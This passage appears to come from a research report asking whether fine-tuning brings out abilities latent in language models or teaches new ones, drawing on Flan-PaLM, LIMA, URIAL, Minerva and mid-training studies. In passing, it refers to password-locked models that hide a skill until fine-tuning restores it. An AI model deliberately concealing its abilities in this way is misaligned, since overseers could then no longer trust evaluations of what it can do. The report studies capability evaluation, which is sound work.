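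Supervised fine-tuning did much worse under the same limits, reaching 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same model, so a researcher who had tried only supervised fine-tuning would have greatly overestimated how much information the model needed.

Morris and colleagues suggest that demonstrations contain too much irrelevant detail. A model trained to reproduce a worked solution also has to learn its wording, and nothing in the solution marks which details matter. In their reinforcement learning, the only feedback is whether each attempt was correct, which is at most one bit per attempt. With 7,500 problems, 4 attempts at each and 3 passes through the data, the rewards contain at most 90,000 bits. Thirteen parameters can retain only a tiny part of that information, though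 the part they retain is apparently useful.

There are several reasons to interpret the 15-point gain cautiously. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so the result is weak evidence of what its base model could do. The starting score is also uncertain. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues list the same model at 88.2 percent on GSM8K before their training, a figure taken from earlier work, and at 91.8 percent after training 13 parameters on harder problems, a gain of less than 4 points. They also mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training, which could explain why it needed fewer trained parameters than Llama at every scale.

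The effect extended beyond GSM8K. Across six mathematics tests, some at competition level, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2 percent. Larger models also needed smaller updates to come close to their best performance, as one would expect if they already had more of the ability.

A short update can still be hard to find. Morris and colleagues needed up to 90,000 attempts at GSM8K problems for a single training run, and repeated the training with different learning rates and random seeds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise count only the length of the finished program, not the work of searching for it. Someone without suitable problems, a way to check the answers or enough computing power might never find the right 208 bits. Once someone has found them, though, anyone with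 the model can copy them with almost no effort. For safety testing, a low bit count is therefore better evidence of how easily an ability could spread than of how easily someone could discover it.

### Cheap to teach is not the same as latent

Even if fine-tuning added few bits, the ability may not have been there already, because some new things also take few bits to teach. Suppose a bank introduces a rule that any transfer above $3,270 needs a second signature. No model trained before the rule was announced could have known it. But if the model can already compare two amounts, a few well-chosen examples will teach it the limit. Choosing one limit out of 1,024 possibilities takes only log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

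Donoway and colleagues give a mathematical account of this kind of learning. If only one of the many rules a model is considering fits an example, that example is enough to identify the rule. They use this to explain why a handful of examples can bring out an existing ability. But the same reasoning applies to the bank's rule, which is new. A low count means that the model had few possibilities left to choose between, and the right one may have been a fact it had never encountered.

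The base model could have followed the rule if someone had stated it in the prompt, so it is reasonable to say that it already had the ability to compare amounts and apply instructions. But it didn't know the limit of $3,270, which the person writing the prompt would have had to supply. Fine-tuning may therefore add very little information and still provide what the model lacked.

A small number of parameters can also hold a complete skill if it is simple enough. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks of just six neurons were enough to play certain Atari games. We therefore could not tell from size alone whether a comparably small addition to a language model had brought out an existing ability or created a new one.

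The inference is stronger when the task would be complex without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues express this by defining the information that a model contains about a task as

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score without the model, and C(T_δ | θ) is the length with it. For the bank's rule, both programs are short if the transfer amount is given as a plain number, so the model contributes little. For GSM8K, a program without the model would have to interpret English, plan the steps and carry them out, so it would presumably be very long. If 4,358 bits are enough with the model, the rest of the information must come from the model.

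That difference can't be measured exactly, because nobody knows the shortest program that solves GSM8K without the model. *TinyGSM* describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters that reached 80.1 percent after training on problems and solutions generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. A program containing that model would take up tens of billions of bits, which gives a rough upper limit. The true minimum could be far lower, but it is hard to believe that a few hundred bytes could replace a language model on problems this varied.

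There is also no agreed number of bits that separates elicitation from teaching. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say there does not seem to be a principled way to choose one, and instead report the whole relationship between program length and score. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* claims only to offer "a potential route" to telling the two apart. The number of bits is more useful when compared with, for example, the number needed to teach the same task to a model known to lack the skill. The multiplication experiment made that comparison, but nobody has a version of Olmo3-32B that went through the same pre-training without learning arithmetic.

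Even so, elicitation is the best explanation for Olmo3-32B's rise to 72.2 percent. The program contained too little information to teach the varied skills that the problems require, and the smaller Olmo3, without pre-training, could not learn them from the full training set. It is less clear what the program brought out. A model that had memorised many similar problems would need just as few bits as one that could reason through unfamiliar ones, so telling them apart would require a test on new kinds of problem.

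## Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses, varied enough that the model learns to carry out requests in general. It can raise a model's scores on many tests at once, whereas fine-tuning on arithmetic targets one skill, and it has raised models' scores above several human baselines. Instruction tuning uses so little computation that many researchers suspect it mainly brings out what the base model could already do.

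### What changes in the answers

A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given the prompt "Can you tell me some common types of renewable energy sources?", it might continue with "Which of these is the cheapest? Which would suit a small house?", as if it were completing a list of quiz questions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the typical failures of base models, along with repeating the question and adding background without answering it. After instruction tuning, the model would respond to the same prompt with something like "Common types include solar, wind, hydroelectric and geothermal power." The base model's pre-training data almost certainly contained those facts many times, but the prompt did not make an answer the most likely continuation.

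The training data consists of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) describes an early experiment at Google in which researchers tuned a model on 62 tasks, such as answering trivia questions, judging the sentiment of film reviews and translating into Spanish. A later version, called Flan, used more than 1,800 tasks. Some of its prompts included solved examples while others gave only the instruction, and some of the answers included step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then tested the model on tasks they had left out of training.

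### Flan-PaLM and the medical pass mark

Google applied Flan to PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that it had pre-trained on 780 billion tokens. Wei and Tay put the compute for tuning at 0.2 percent of the compute for pre-training. By the usual estimate, pre-training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and tuning about 5 × 10²¹, enough for some 1.6 billion tokens. That is still roughly a billion words of text, which could contain a good deal that was new to the model.

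*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), also from Google, compared PaLM with its tuned version, Flan-PaLM, on medical questions. The prompts for both models included a few solved examples before each question, which showed even the untuned PaLM what kind of answer to give. The table sets their scores beside human baselines, most of which come from *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of models on the same tests.

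| Test | Human baseline | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam questions) | 60% to pass, 87% for experts | 58.9% | 60.3% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exam questions) | 50% to pass, 90% for experts | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 78% for one human rater | 55.0% | 79.0% |

PaLM had already passed MedMCQA. On MedQA, Flan-PaLM passed and PaLM fell 1.1 points short, but only 1.4 points separated them. Majority voting over 11 reasoned answers to each question raised Flan-PaLM's score to 67.6 percent, a gain about five times as large as the one from instruction tuning. The same voting might well have raised PaLM's score above the pass mark.

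Results for Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, also suggest that prompting and sampling mattered more than tuning on MedQA. Codex scored about 56 percent in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) when it gave only its most probable answer, but *From Small to Large* lists a 2022 score of 60.2 percent for it. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) nevertheless credits Med-PaLM, a further-tuned version of Flan-PaLM, as the first model to exceed the pass mark. Treating Med-PaLM as the first to pass would credit tuning with an ability that PaLM had very nearly shown without it. Models took longer to exceed the expert baseline, but by 2026 all 14 models in *From Small to Large* passed MedQA, and the best beat the expert score by 7.7 points.

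Smaller models gained more from the tuning. The MedQA score of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 25.7 to 35.4 percent, and that of the 62-billion version from 40.9 to 46.1. Each question has four options, so before tuning the smallest PaLM did no better than chance, even with solved examples in its prompt. Either it had some medical knowledge that the examples did not bring out, or the tuning taught it something.

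On PubMedQA, tuning took the largest model from 23 points below the human score to 1 point above it. Each question has a yes, no or maybe answer and comes with an abstract that supports it, so the model needs few stored medical facts. PaLM seems to have had trouble handling the task. The 540-billion-parameter version scored lower than the 62-billion one (57.8 percent), and the smallest Flan-PaLM scored higher than both (67.6 percent), which would be odd if the scores reflected what each model knew. However, Flan's 1,800 tasks may have included very similar exercises, and the models could have learned the task from those. The lead over the human rater is also unreliable, since one point is only 5 of the test's 500 questions and Flan-PaLM fell to 75.2 percent with majority voting.

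Wei and Tay report that Flan-U-PaLM scored 75.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, using step-by-step answers and voting. U-PaLM is a model given a short extra stage of pre-training, and Flan-U-PaLM adds Flan instruction tuning. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* compares the two on 31 professional medicine questions from MMLU. Answering directly, U-PaLM got 27 right (87.1 percent) and Flan-U-PaLM got 28 (90.3 percent), so instruction tuning added only one correct answer. U-PaLM had already matched the expert score of 87 percent.

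### A thousand examples

If instruction tuning mostly brings out existing abilities, it should work with much less data than Flan used. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can imitate many kinds of writing, and on this view it only has to learn that users want the kind a helpful assistant would produce.

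The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing instruction dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The set contains about 750,000 tokens, so 15 passes would process about 11 million, less than 1 percent of the estimate for Flan-PaLM.

Crowd workers compared the responses of the tuned model, LIMA, with those of commercial models from April 2023 on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or saw no significant difference in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with OpenAI's DaVinci003. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57 percent of its comparisons with LIMA. They also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of a version of the same base model that the team had tuned on 52,000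 examples.

The effect carried over to requests unlike those in the training set. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 responses to such requests and rated 45 percent of them excellent and 20 percent failures, compared with 50 and 12 percent in their main sample of 50. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although its training set contained none, and adding 30 sample dialogues greatly improved this ability. So few dialogues could hardly have taught the model to converse from nothing, so they probably brought out an ability it already had.

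### The same behaviour from a prompt

LIMA's training set was small, but it contained hundreds of pages of good answers, and the model might have learned some of their content. Lin and colleagues ruled this out by not training the model. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request. These tokens contain a general description of a helpful assistant and three sample requests with answers. One is the question about renewable energy, another asks how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating his rights, and the last asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Its answer offers sympathy and constructive suggestions while explaining the ethical problem.

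OpenAI's models graded the responses to 1,000 varied requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy. The table compares base models using URIAL against the official tuned versions.

| Base model | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With a plain template and no examples, Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 and Llama-2-70B averaged 3.33. URIAL therefore closed most of the gap for the weakest model and more than closed it for the other two.

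This is strong evidence of elicitation because URIAL changes none of the model's parameters. The prompt can show the model what tone and layout to use, but three fixed examples can't contain the answers to 1,000 requests about medicine, history or finance. Any correct information in the responses about those subjects must come from the base model. When Lin and colleagues replaced the three examples with different ones, Mistral-7B scored 4.64 instead of 4.63, so the subjects of the examples seem to matter very little.

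To see what tuning changes within an answer, the team also checked how the base model would have ranked each token in a tuned Llama 2 model's answers, given the same preceding text. The token was the base model's top choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens that shifted most were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while the words containing the facts had usually not shifted. This comparison is weaker evidence than URIAL, because the base model is following text that the tuned model wrote. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would still fall outside the top three, and in a calculation, changing one token can make the result right or wrong.

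URIAL does not reproduce everything that tuning achieves. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested it on more base models using MT-Bench, which makes a follow-up request after each response. With URIAL, only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, which Lin and colleagues had also used, matched their official tuned versions on the opening request. On the follow-up, URIAL did significantly worse than tuning, perhaps because its examples contain no follow-ups. A longer prompt might fix that, and the failed attempts to unlock password-locked models showed that one unsuccessful method is poor evidence that an ability is absent. Lin and colleagues expect that models may still need tuning for mathematics and programming.

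### Scores that keep rising

Critics of the hypothesis doubted that a model's style was a fair test of its abilities. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test, while the arithmetic version solved 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4 percent of the time and the arithmetic version 0.24 percent. Preference judgements like those in the LIMA study can evidently favour a pleasant answer that is wrong.

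Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned several base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, following instructions and questions that require combining several facts. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 10, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.26. The returns diminish, but performance had not levelled off within the thousands of examples the team used.

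To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes that Llama 3 still made. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and calculation kept falling up to the full training set. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

Raghavendra and colleagues' results refute the claim that a handful of examples is enough for the best possible performance, but they don't establish that fine-tuning created the ability to reason. A base model that already reasons correctly on some attempts could need thousands of examples to become reliable, and its reasoning errors would fall as the number of examples grew. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". They also found that models that scored higher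 before fine-tuning stayed ahead at every amount of data, so pre-training continued to matter.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied in 2026 that the dispute arose because the original hypothesis did not define how good the performance had to be. Their version measures how much help a model needs by the length of a program, as in their arithmetic experiments, and claims that short programs can bring pre-trained models to high scores on many complex tasks. Going beyond those scores may take far more information. The revised claim is easier to defend but weaker, since it leaves open that later training teaches whatever the highest scores require.

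They found signs of such teaching on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. SmolLM3's best score was 49.6 percent when they started from the pre-trained model and 70.5 percent when they started from the post-trained one. Post-training had apparently added something that their fine-tuning of the base model could not. But post-training had included training material for IFEval, so part of the increase may come from practice for the test.

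### Format, knowledge and reasoning

The case for elicitation is strongest for format and obedience, meaning that the model answers the request in a suitable form. URIAL gets much of this from a prompt, and formatting errors level off within about 100 examples. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's tuning of InstructGPT used about 0.31 percent as much compute as the original training, and that matching its effect on instruction following by pre-training alone would have taken more than 3,900 times as much compute as the original training. The tuning brought no gain on many other language tests, as one would expect if it changed how the model responds to requests but left most of its skills unchanged.

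Instruction tuning also gives users better access to knowledge that the model has stored. To make Med-PaLM, Google's researchers froze Flan-PaLM's weights and trained only a short string of numbers that acts as an extra prompt, using 40 sample answers approved by clinicians. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023; preprint 2022), clinicians judged that 61.9 percent of Flan-PaLM's long answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.6 percent of Med-PaLM's and 92.9 percent of those written by other clinicians. The test had only 140 questions, each rated by one clinician, and some of the improvement may be in presentation. Still, 40 answers can't supply the medical knowledge for 140 different questions, so most of it must already have been in the model.

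Raghavendra and colleagues found similar evidence. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, the date they give for the end of Llama 3's pre-training data. The base model answered 8 percent of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on other questions that contained no information about these events, it answered 32 percent correctly. The extra correct answers must have come from stored knowledge or informed guesses. This fits the view that supervised fine-tuning mainly elicits knowledge a model already has, which *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as dominant. But tuning can also make knowledge harder to reach. Lin and colleagues found that Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly stated that Facebook had changed its company name, while the official tuned version denied it.

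Skill at multi-step problems is harder to classify. On the 31 MMLU medicine questions, U-PaLM got 27 right when it answered directly but only 18 when it had to reason step by step. Flan-U-PaLM got 25 right with step-by-step reasoning. Since U-PaLM could already answer most of the questions, Flan's worked examples probably taught the model to write out its reasoning without making mistakes, rather than teaching it medicine. The steady gains on GSM8K are more ambiguous because that benchmark mostly tests reasoning. Errors would fall whether the model became more consistent or learned new methods. To tell which happened, researchers would have to sample the base model many times on the problems that only the tuned model appears to solve.

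## Minerva: continued training on mathematics

Instruction tuning mostly shows a model how to respond. Continued pre-training trains it on billions more tokens of text, which gives it far more opportunity to learn something new. In 2022, researchers at Google used this method to turn PaLM, the model behind Flan-PaLM, into a mathematics model called Minerva. The largest version scored 33.6 percent on a test of competition problems, up from 8.8 percent before the extra training.

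### The training and the scores

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) continued the next-token training of PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, using 38.5 billion tokens of technical text. Of these, 17.5 billion came from web pages containing mathematics and 21 billion from research papers on arXiv, a preprint server. The team kept the formulas intact when cleaning the web pages. According to the paper, neither source was part of PaLM's pre-training. Technical text made up 95 percent of the training mixture, and the rest was general text of the kind PaLM had already seen.

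The main test was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). One problem asks how many different pairs someone can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles (the answer is seven). The model has to produce a number or an expression instead of picking from a list, so guessing rarely works. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tried scored between 3.0 and 6.9 percent.

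| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The PaLM column and the first Minerva column give scores for a single answer to each problem. For voting, the team sampled 256 answers per problem from the two smaller Minerva models and 64 from the largest. The smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM, which has more than 60 times as many parameters.

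The gains on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, varied much more between models. The 62-billion-parameter model improved from 33.0 to 52.4 percent, but the largest only from 56.5 to 58.8. The extra training helped the largest model mainly with the harder mathematics, at which PaLM was still poor. If it had only made the model write out its working more carefully, it would probably have helped on both tests.

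### Six students and twenty problems

The human baseline for MATH comes from six university students. Hendrycks and colleagues gave them 20 randomly chosen problems and an hour to solve them without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, or 40 percent. One who was indifferent to it solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. The other two each solved 18. One had competed several times in the USA's national olympiad, and the other had won three gold medals at the international one.

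The largest Minerva scored below the 40 percent line with a single answer per problem, but with voting, both it and the 62-billion-parameter version passed it. That line is one reluctant student's score on only 20 problems, so it is very uncertain. A student who could solve 40 percent of all MATH problems might easily score anywhere from 20 to 60 percent on a set that small. The other five students all scored at least 65 percent, well above Minerva's best result, so passing the line is not enough to say that Minerva reached human level.

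On Poland's national mathematics exam, which about 270,000 students take each year, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 57 percent, the same as the 2021 national average, and the largest version scored 65 percent. The comparison with students is approximate because Lewkowycz and colleagues used the 2022 exam and left out three problems that rely on graphs. There is also no PaLM score on the same exam, so the results don't show how much the extra training contributed.

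Passing 40 percent on MATH seems to have required both continued training and voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues report a voting score for PaLM on GSM8K (74.4 percent) but not on MATH, so their results don't rule out that voting alone would have been enough. However, voting multiplied Minerva's MATH scores by between 1.5 and 1.8, and the largest PaLM's score would have had to rise 4.5-fold. The weakest Minerva gained the most in proportion, so voting might have raised PaLM's score by a larger factor, but probably not by 4.5.

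Voting added 17 points to the largest Minerva's score without further training, so that gain was elicitation. It is harder to tell where the 25 points from training came from.

### The smallest share and the highest score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 780 billion pre-training tokens for both the smallest and the largest PaLM. The compute fractions follow from the token counts, assuming the middle model had about the same number. The table also gives the approximate number of passes over the mathematical text in each model's training, and the training compute by the usual estimate.

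| Parameters | Extra tokens | Compute fraction | Passes through the text | Extra compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 164 billion | 21% | 4.0 | 8.5 × 10²¹ |
| 62 billion | 109 billion | 14% | 2.7 | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 540 billion | 26 billion | 3% | 0.6 | 8.4 × 10²² |

All three fractions are below the one third that European guidance uses as a legal threshold, but far above the 0.2 percent that Google used for Flan. The extra stage that produced U-PaLM was similarly light. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports that it used 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.16 percent.

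The largest Minerva model trained on the least mathematical text and still scored highest. It did not get through the whole collection even once, while the smallest model went through it about four times. If the documents had taught the skill from nothing, the model that trained on them most might be expected to do best. The result can therefore look like evidence of elicitation, meaning that the largest PaLM already had considerable mathematical ability and needed only a little further training to use it.

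However, larger networks also tend to learn more from the same amount of text, so the largest model could have learned more new mathematics from fewer pages. The compute fraction is misleading too. It is only 3 percent because the largest model's original training used so much compute. In absolute terms, that model received about ten times as much extra compute as the smallest. This was enough to pre-train the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from scratch more than twice, based on the 3.74 × 10²² FLOP that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives for its pre-training.

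Lewkowycz and colleagues examined 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved and the smallest Minerva did not. The smallest model reasoned incorrectly in 82 of them and miscalculated in 70, but relied on a false fact in only 16. Training on the documents more often had evidently not made up for the smallest model's weaker reasoning. These mistakes do not show whether the larger model did better because of its pre-training or because it could learn more from the new text.

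### Memorised answers

Competition problems circulate widely on the web, so Minerva might have seen the test questions with their solutions. The team checked for this in three ways. They took the 100 correctly solved problems on which the 62-billion-parameter model's answers agreed most, and searched the mathematical web pages for similar text. None of the 250 closest passages contained any of these problems. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and it did not clearly do better on the originals. Finally, they discarded sampled solutions that closely resembled the official ones, and the voting score fell only slightly.

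These checks make it unlikely that Minerva was mostly reciting answers. But the search covered only the new web pages and not PaLM's original training data, and none of the checks was designed to find out when the model had learned its methods. A model would pass them whether it learned to solve quadratic equations in pre-training or from the new documents.

A later project found more overlap between test problems and training data, but no sign that it raised scores. In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained Code Llama, Meta's programming model, on a public collection of 55 billion tokens of papers, web pages and code. About 7 percent of the MATH test problems shared a run of 30 words or symbols with that collection. On the hardest problems, the larger Llemma model correctly answered 6.1 percent of those with an overlap and 6.4 percent of those without. Many of the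 matching pages contained no solution.

### Sampling the wrong model

Minerva could solve many more problems than it got right in a single attempt. In 256 attempts, the 62-billion-parameter version reached the right answer at least once on 84.5 percent of MATH problems. Some of these answers were right by accident. One problem asks how many whole numbers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. The model cubed 25 and 250, drew a meaningless conclusion from their logarithms, and got the correct answer, 222. After allowing for such cases, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate the true figure at above 68 percent in their main text and at least 65 percent in an appendix.

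The test shows that much of Minerva's ability remained latent after its training. Finding out whether the training itself elicited an existing ability would require sampling PaLM in the same way, because PaLM's single-answer score doesn't show how its correct answers are spread across problems. If the 62-billion-parameter PaLM had a 4.4 percent chance of solving each problem, it would solve nearly all of them at least once in 256 attempts, and Minerva's training would look like elicitation. If it instead always solved the same 4.4 percent of the problems and never the rest, its average score would be the same but its pass@256 would be only 4.4 percent, and the training would look like the creation of a new ability.

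### New documents and new skills

Lewkowycz and colleagues list their sources as absent from pre-training, meaning that PaLM had not been trained on those documents, but it had certainly been trained on others about mathematics. A description of PaLM's training data quoted in *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) includes filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia and source code. These 780 billion tokens must have included many explanations of school algebra, so a new page about quadratic equations need not contain a new method. However, PaLM could have learned very little from a page in its pre-training data if the page's formulas had been lost in processing.

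In a smaller experiment, the Minerva team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH's training problems, which come with full solutions in the same style as the test. PaLM's score rose from 1.5 to 5.6 percent, still far below Minerva's 14.1. The same fine-tuning didn't help Minerva, which then scored 13.4 percent at best. If PaLM had already had the skill and only needed to learn what a MATH solution looks like, thousands of examples should have been enough. In the password-locked models, a single worked solution had restored much of the hidden skill.

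The result is good evidence that the smallest PaLM lacked most of the ability it later gained from training on technical text. It isn't proof, because fine-tuning sometimes failed to bring out abilities that the password-locked models already had. We can also infer little from it about the largest PaLM, which started from a much higher score.

More training of any kind might also have helped PaLM. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DeepSeekMath* with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They continued its training on different kinds of text and compared the results.

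| Additional training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 400 billion tokens of general text | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 400 billion tokens of code | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| 150 billion tokens of arXiv papers | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 150 billion tokens of mathematical web pages | 20.5% | 13.1% |

General text made almost no difference, even though the model was trained on more than twice as much of it, so the content of the mathematical pages must have mattered. Shao and colleagues had removed pages that shared a run of ten words with a test question, which makes direct copying a less likely explanation. The amount of mathematical text was also very large, and far less should have been enough if training had only brought out an ability the model already had.

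The arXiv papers are the clearest case of new documents that brought no measurable new skill. Thousands of research papers presumably contain plenty of mathematics that is new to a small model, but training on them did not help it solve competition problems. A larger DeepSeek model also did not improve on MATH after training on such papers. *MathPile* (2023) reports a similar result for another company's model, whose score rose slightly on GSM8K and fell on MATH. Such papers made up nearly half of Minerva's training mixture, so they may have contributed little to its MATH score. Shao and colleagues caution that they did not test the papers in combination with other text or on larger models.

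Training on mathematical web pages also raised the small model's scores on tests that had little to do with competition problems. Its score on MMLU rose from 24.5 to 32.3 percent, and its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 28.1 to 32.5. By the generalisation test, gains outside mathematics suggest that the model already had some broader ability. But it had started at the level of chance on MMLU, and could equally have learned a more general way of working through questions.

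Formatting accounts for part of the gain in some models. Azerbayev and colleagues tested their Llemma models on 32 questions from an SAT exam held in May 2023, after they had collected nearly all their training text. The smaller Llemma got 17 right, compared with 3 for the Code Llama model it was built from. Random guessing would have got about 8. Code Llama scored below chance largely because it often failed to finish with a valid answer, and learning to do so is closer to elicitation than to learning mathematics. The larger Code Llama had no obvious problem of this kind. It got 13 right before the extra training and 23 after, on questions too new to have been in the training text.

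Later models also show that reaching Minerva's level does not require an enormous base model. Shao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter coding model that scored 12.5 percent on MATH. After training on 500 billion more tokens, over half of them from mathematical web pages, it scored 36.2 percent, slightly more than the largest Minerva. A small model can evidently acquire this ability by training on enough suitable text.

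For small models, the evidence that continued training created a new ability is fairly strong. Neither worked examples of the test nor more general text produced the ability, but large amounts of mathematics did. The largest PaLM is harder to judge because it could already solve more than half of the grade-school problems, it was trained on only part of the new text, and the experiments that support creation all used models a small fraction of its size. Its continued training probably brought out some existing ability and created some new ability, but there is no good way to tell how much of each without samples from PaLM on the same problems.

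### Old steps in a new order

The two readings may also be too simple, because a model can know every step of a solution without being able to put them together. In one MATH problem, the solver must find where the line through (5, 10) parallel to y = 4x + 6 crosses the y-axis. This requires knowing that parallel lines have the same slope, writing the equation of the new line, and setting x to zero. PaLM might have managed each step separately and still failed to combine them to reach the answer, −10.

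*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring separately how often the base model produces a complete correct solution when sampled many times and how reliably it carries out each step when someone else has set that step up. If the model does well on both, further training only has to amplify what is there. If it can carry out the steps but hardly ever produces a whole solution, it has to learn to combine them. If it also fails at the steps, it probably has to acquire some of them first, though Qu warns that a badly designed test of the steps could give the same result.

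Learning to combine known steps counts as creating an ability if the whole solution was previously out of the base model's practical reach. The mathematical web pages could have taught Minerva to combine steps in this way even if they contained no unfamiliar rules. They were full of formulas in running text, and some were homework-help pages that worked through problems from start to finish. Such pages would greatly expand what the model could do, even though they would add little by the test of data novelty.

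Qu's experiments with three small language models suggest that models can struggle to combine steps they can already do separately. Some of the models could reliably carry out each step, but reinforcement learning did not improve them because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After a modest amount of training on combined steps, reinforcement learning worked well.

### From Minerva to mid-training

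Minerva learned from ordinary web pages and papers. Developers now often include mathematical training in mid-training. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), they commonly add large amounts of synthetic reasoning, such as step-by-step solutions and chains of proof. If a stronger model writes that reasoning, training on it could more plausibly create a new ability than Minerva's training could.

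*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) compares mid-training a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on raw text and on the same text with added reasoning. The added reasoning improved the model more, and the lead remained after both versions had gone through reinforcement learning. This fits the finding that arXiv papers did not help, possibly because they rarely spell out the elementary steps that competition problems require.

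*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that mid-training is meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, not to teach it new knowledge. Mid-training does this by instilling habits such as checking answers, going back after mistakes and dividing problems into parts. But a habit the model did not have before is a new ability in the sense used here, even if it comes with no new facts. The guide cites the OctoThinker experiment, in which the same reinforcement learning greatly improved a Qwen model's reasoning but failed on a Llama model. It attributes the difference to the reasoning-heavy text in Qwen's mid-training.

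*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* reports a similar result from a controlled study in which the researchers chose all of the training data. With the same total compute, mid-training combined with reinforcement learning did 10.8 percent better on the hardest unfamiliar problems than reinforcement learning alone.

Whether a later fine-tune looks light therefore depends on which model counts as the base. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts typical mid-training at 100 to 500 billion tokens, several times what the largest Minerva model received. A short run of reinforcement learning after mid-training may do little more than bring out abilities the model already has. But if the base is the model before mid-training, the same improvement took hundreds of billions of tokens, and some of the abilities behind it may have been new.

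## Reasoning models trained on few examples or on checkable answers

Minerva's gains took billions of tokens of mathematical text. By 2025, developers were including far more mathematics in ordinary training, and two research teams found that about 1,000 worked solutions were enough to make a general model good at competition problems. Other teams made large gains with reinforcement learning, which needs no worked solutions. Researchers disagree about whether either method creates reasoning ability, and the answer depends partly on how many attempts they allow the base model.

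### A thousand worked solutions

Both teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that had already been instruction-tuned. Their hardest mathematics test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose top scorers go on to the national olympiad. It has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

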